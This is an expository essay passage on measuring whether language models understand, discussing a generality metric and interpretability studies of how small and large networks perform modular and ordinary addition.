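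Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would avoid such questions. They write about the word "intelligence", but their argument applies equally to "understanding". They point out that researchers don't agree on what intelligence is, and that rankings on the ARC puzzles differ from rankings by user preference. They propose measuring how broadly and reliably a model succeeds. Let $\psi(h)$ be its success rate on tasks of difficulty $h$. Because models with the same average can have different curves, they base their measure on the curve's shape and define generality as $1/S$, where

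$$S^2=\int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

and $\bar h$ is the average difficulty, weighted by success.

This formula can assign lower generality to a more capable model. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond has $S^2=1/12$, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 2 has $S^2=8/12$. The second model can do everything the first can and more, yet its generality is only about a third as high. The whole curve is therefore more useful than the single number. But the curve only describes success on the tasks tested, and people ask about understanding partly because they want a reason to expect success on other tasks.

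The disagreement is smaller if one separates what understanding is from how to detect it, as Potts, Icard and colleagues do in their section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Full understanding could be all-or-nothing even though evidence for it always comes in degrees. They thought it might be premature to doubt that future models could understand language, but they did not claim that any model did.

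### Arithmetic inside the network

If different processes can produce the same answers, researchers can try to examine the process itself. The clearest success is a 2023 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a very small network, a one-layer transformer that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network treats each number as an angle, like a position on a clock face with 113 marks. For a few whole numbers $k$, it represents the inputs $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It combines them with identities such as

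$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)-\sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

and gives each possible answer $c$ a score close to a weighted sum of the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. With $c=37$, the value of $a+b-c$ is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine reaches its maximum of 1. No other answer achieves this. When Nanda and colleagues removed the components for these few frequencies, the network failed, and when they kept only those components, it still worked.

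This is much stronger evidence of a general method than a test score alone, because it explains why the network succeeds on pairs absent from its training. A network can also fail a test while it is developing a general method. This one first memorised its training pairs and did badly on new ones. The general method was already forming then, but the memorised answers outweighed it, so a tester who saw only the wrong answers would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned nothing general.

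Larger models seem to work less neatly. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied several language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, as they answered short sums directly, and found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain last digit, and make matching answers more probable. For 47 + 38, one neuron might raise the probability of results from 80 to 89 and another that of results ending in 5, so only 85 is raised by both. Nikankin and colleagues describe this as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums.

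In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku also used separate paths for different parts of a calculation. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Its answer and its explanation of addition were both correct, but the explanation did not match the process the researchers had found.

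Knowing that a model adds with such a patchwork of partial rules lets us predict more than we could from its answers alone. It should do well where the rules overlap enough to single out one answer, and fail where they don't, for instance on much longer numbers. The model doesn't understand addition if understanding is all-or-nothing, but it understands part of it if understanding comes in degrees. Someone who prefers to state a range of success would report which sums it can do.

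Internal evidence needs interpretation too. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) also studied GPT-J and argued that it adds with a clock-like method similar to the small network's. Both accounts may be partly right, since a neuron that responds to last digits could also be part of a method based on angles. These studies covered small sums that the models answered in one step. A model that writes out its working could apply the school method, even if each step still depends on a collection of partial rules.
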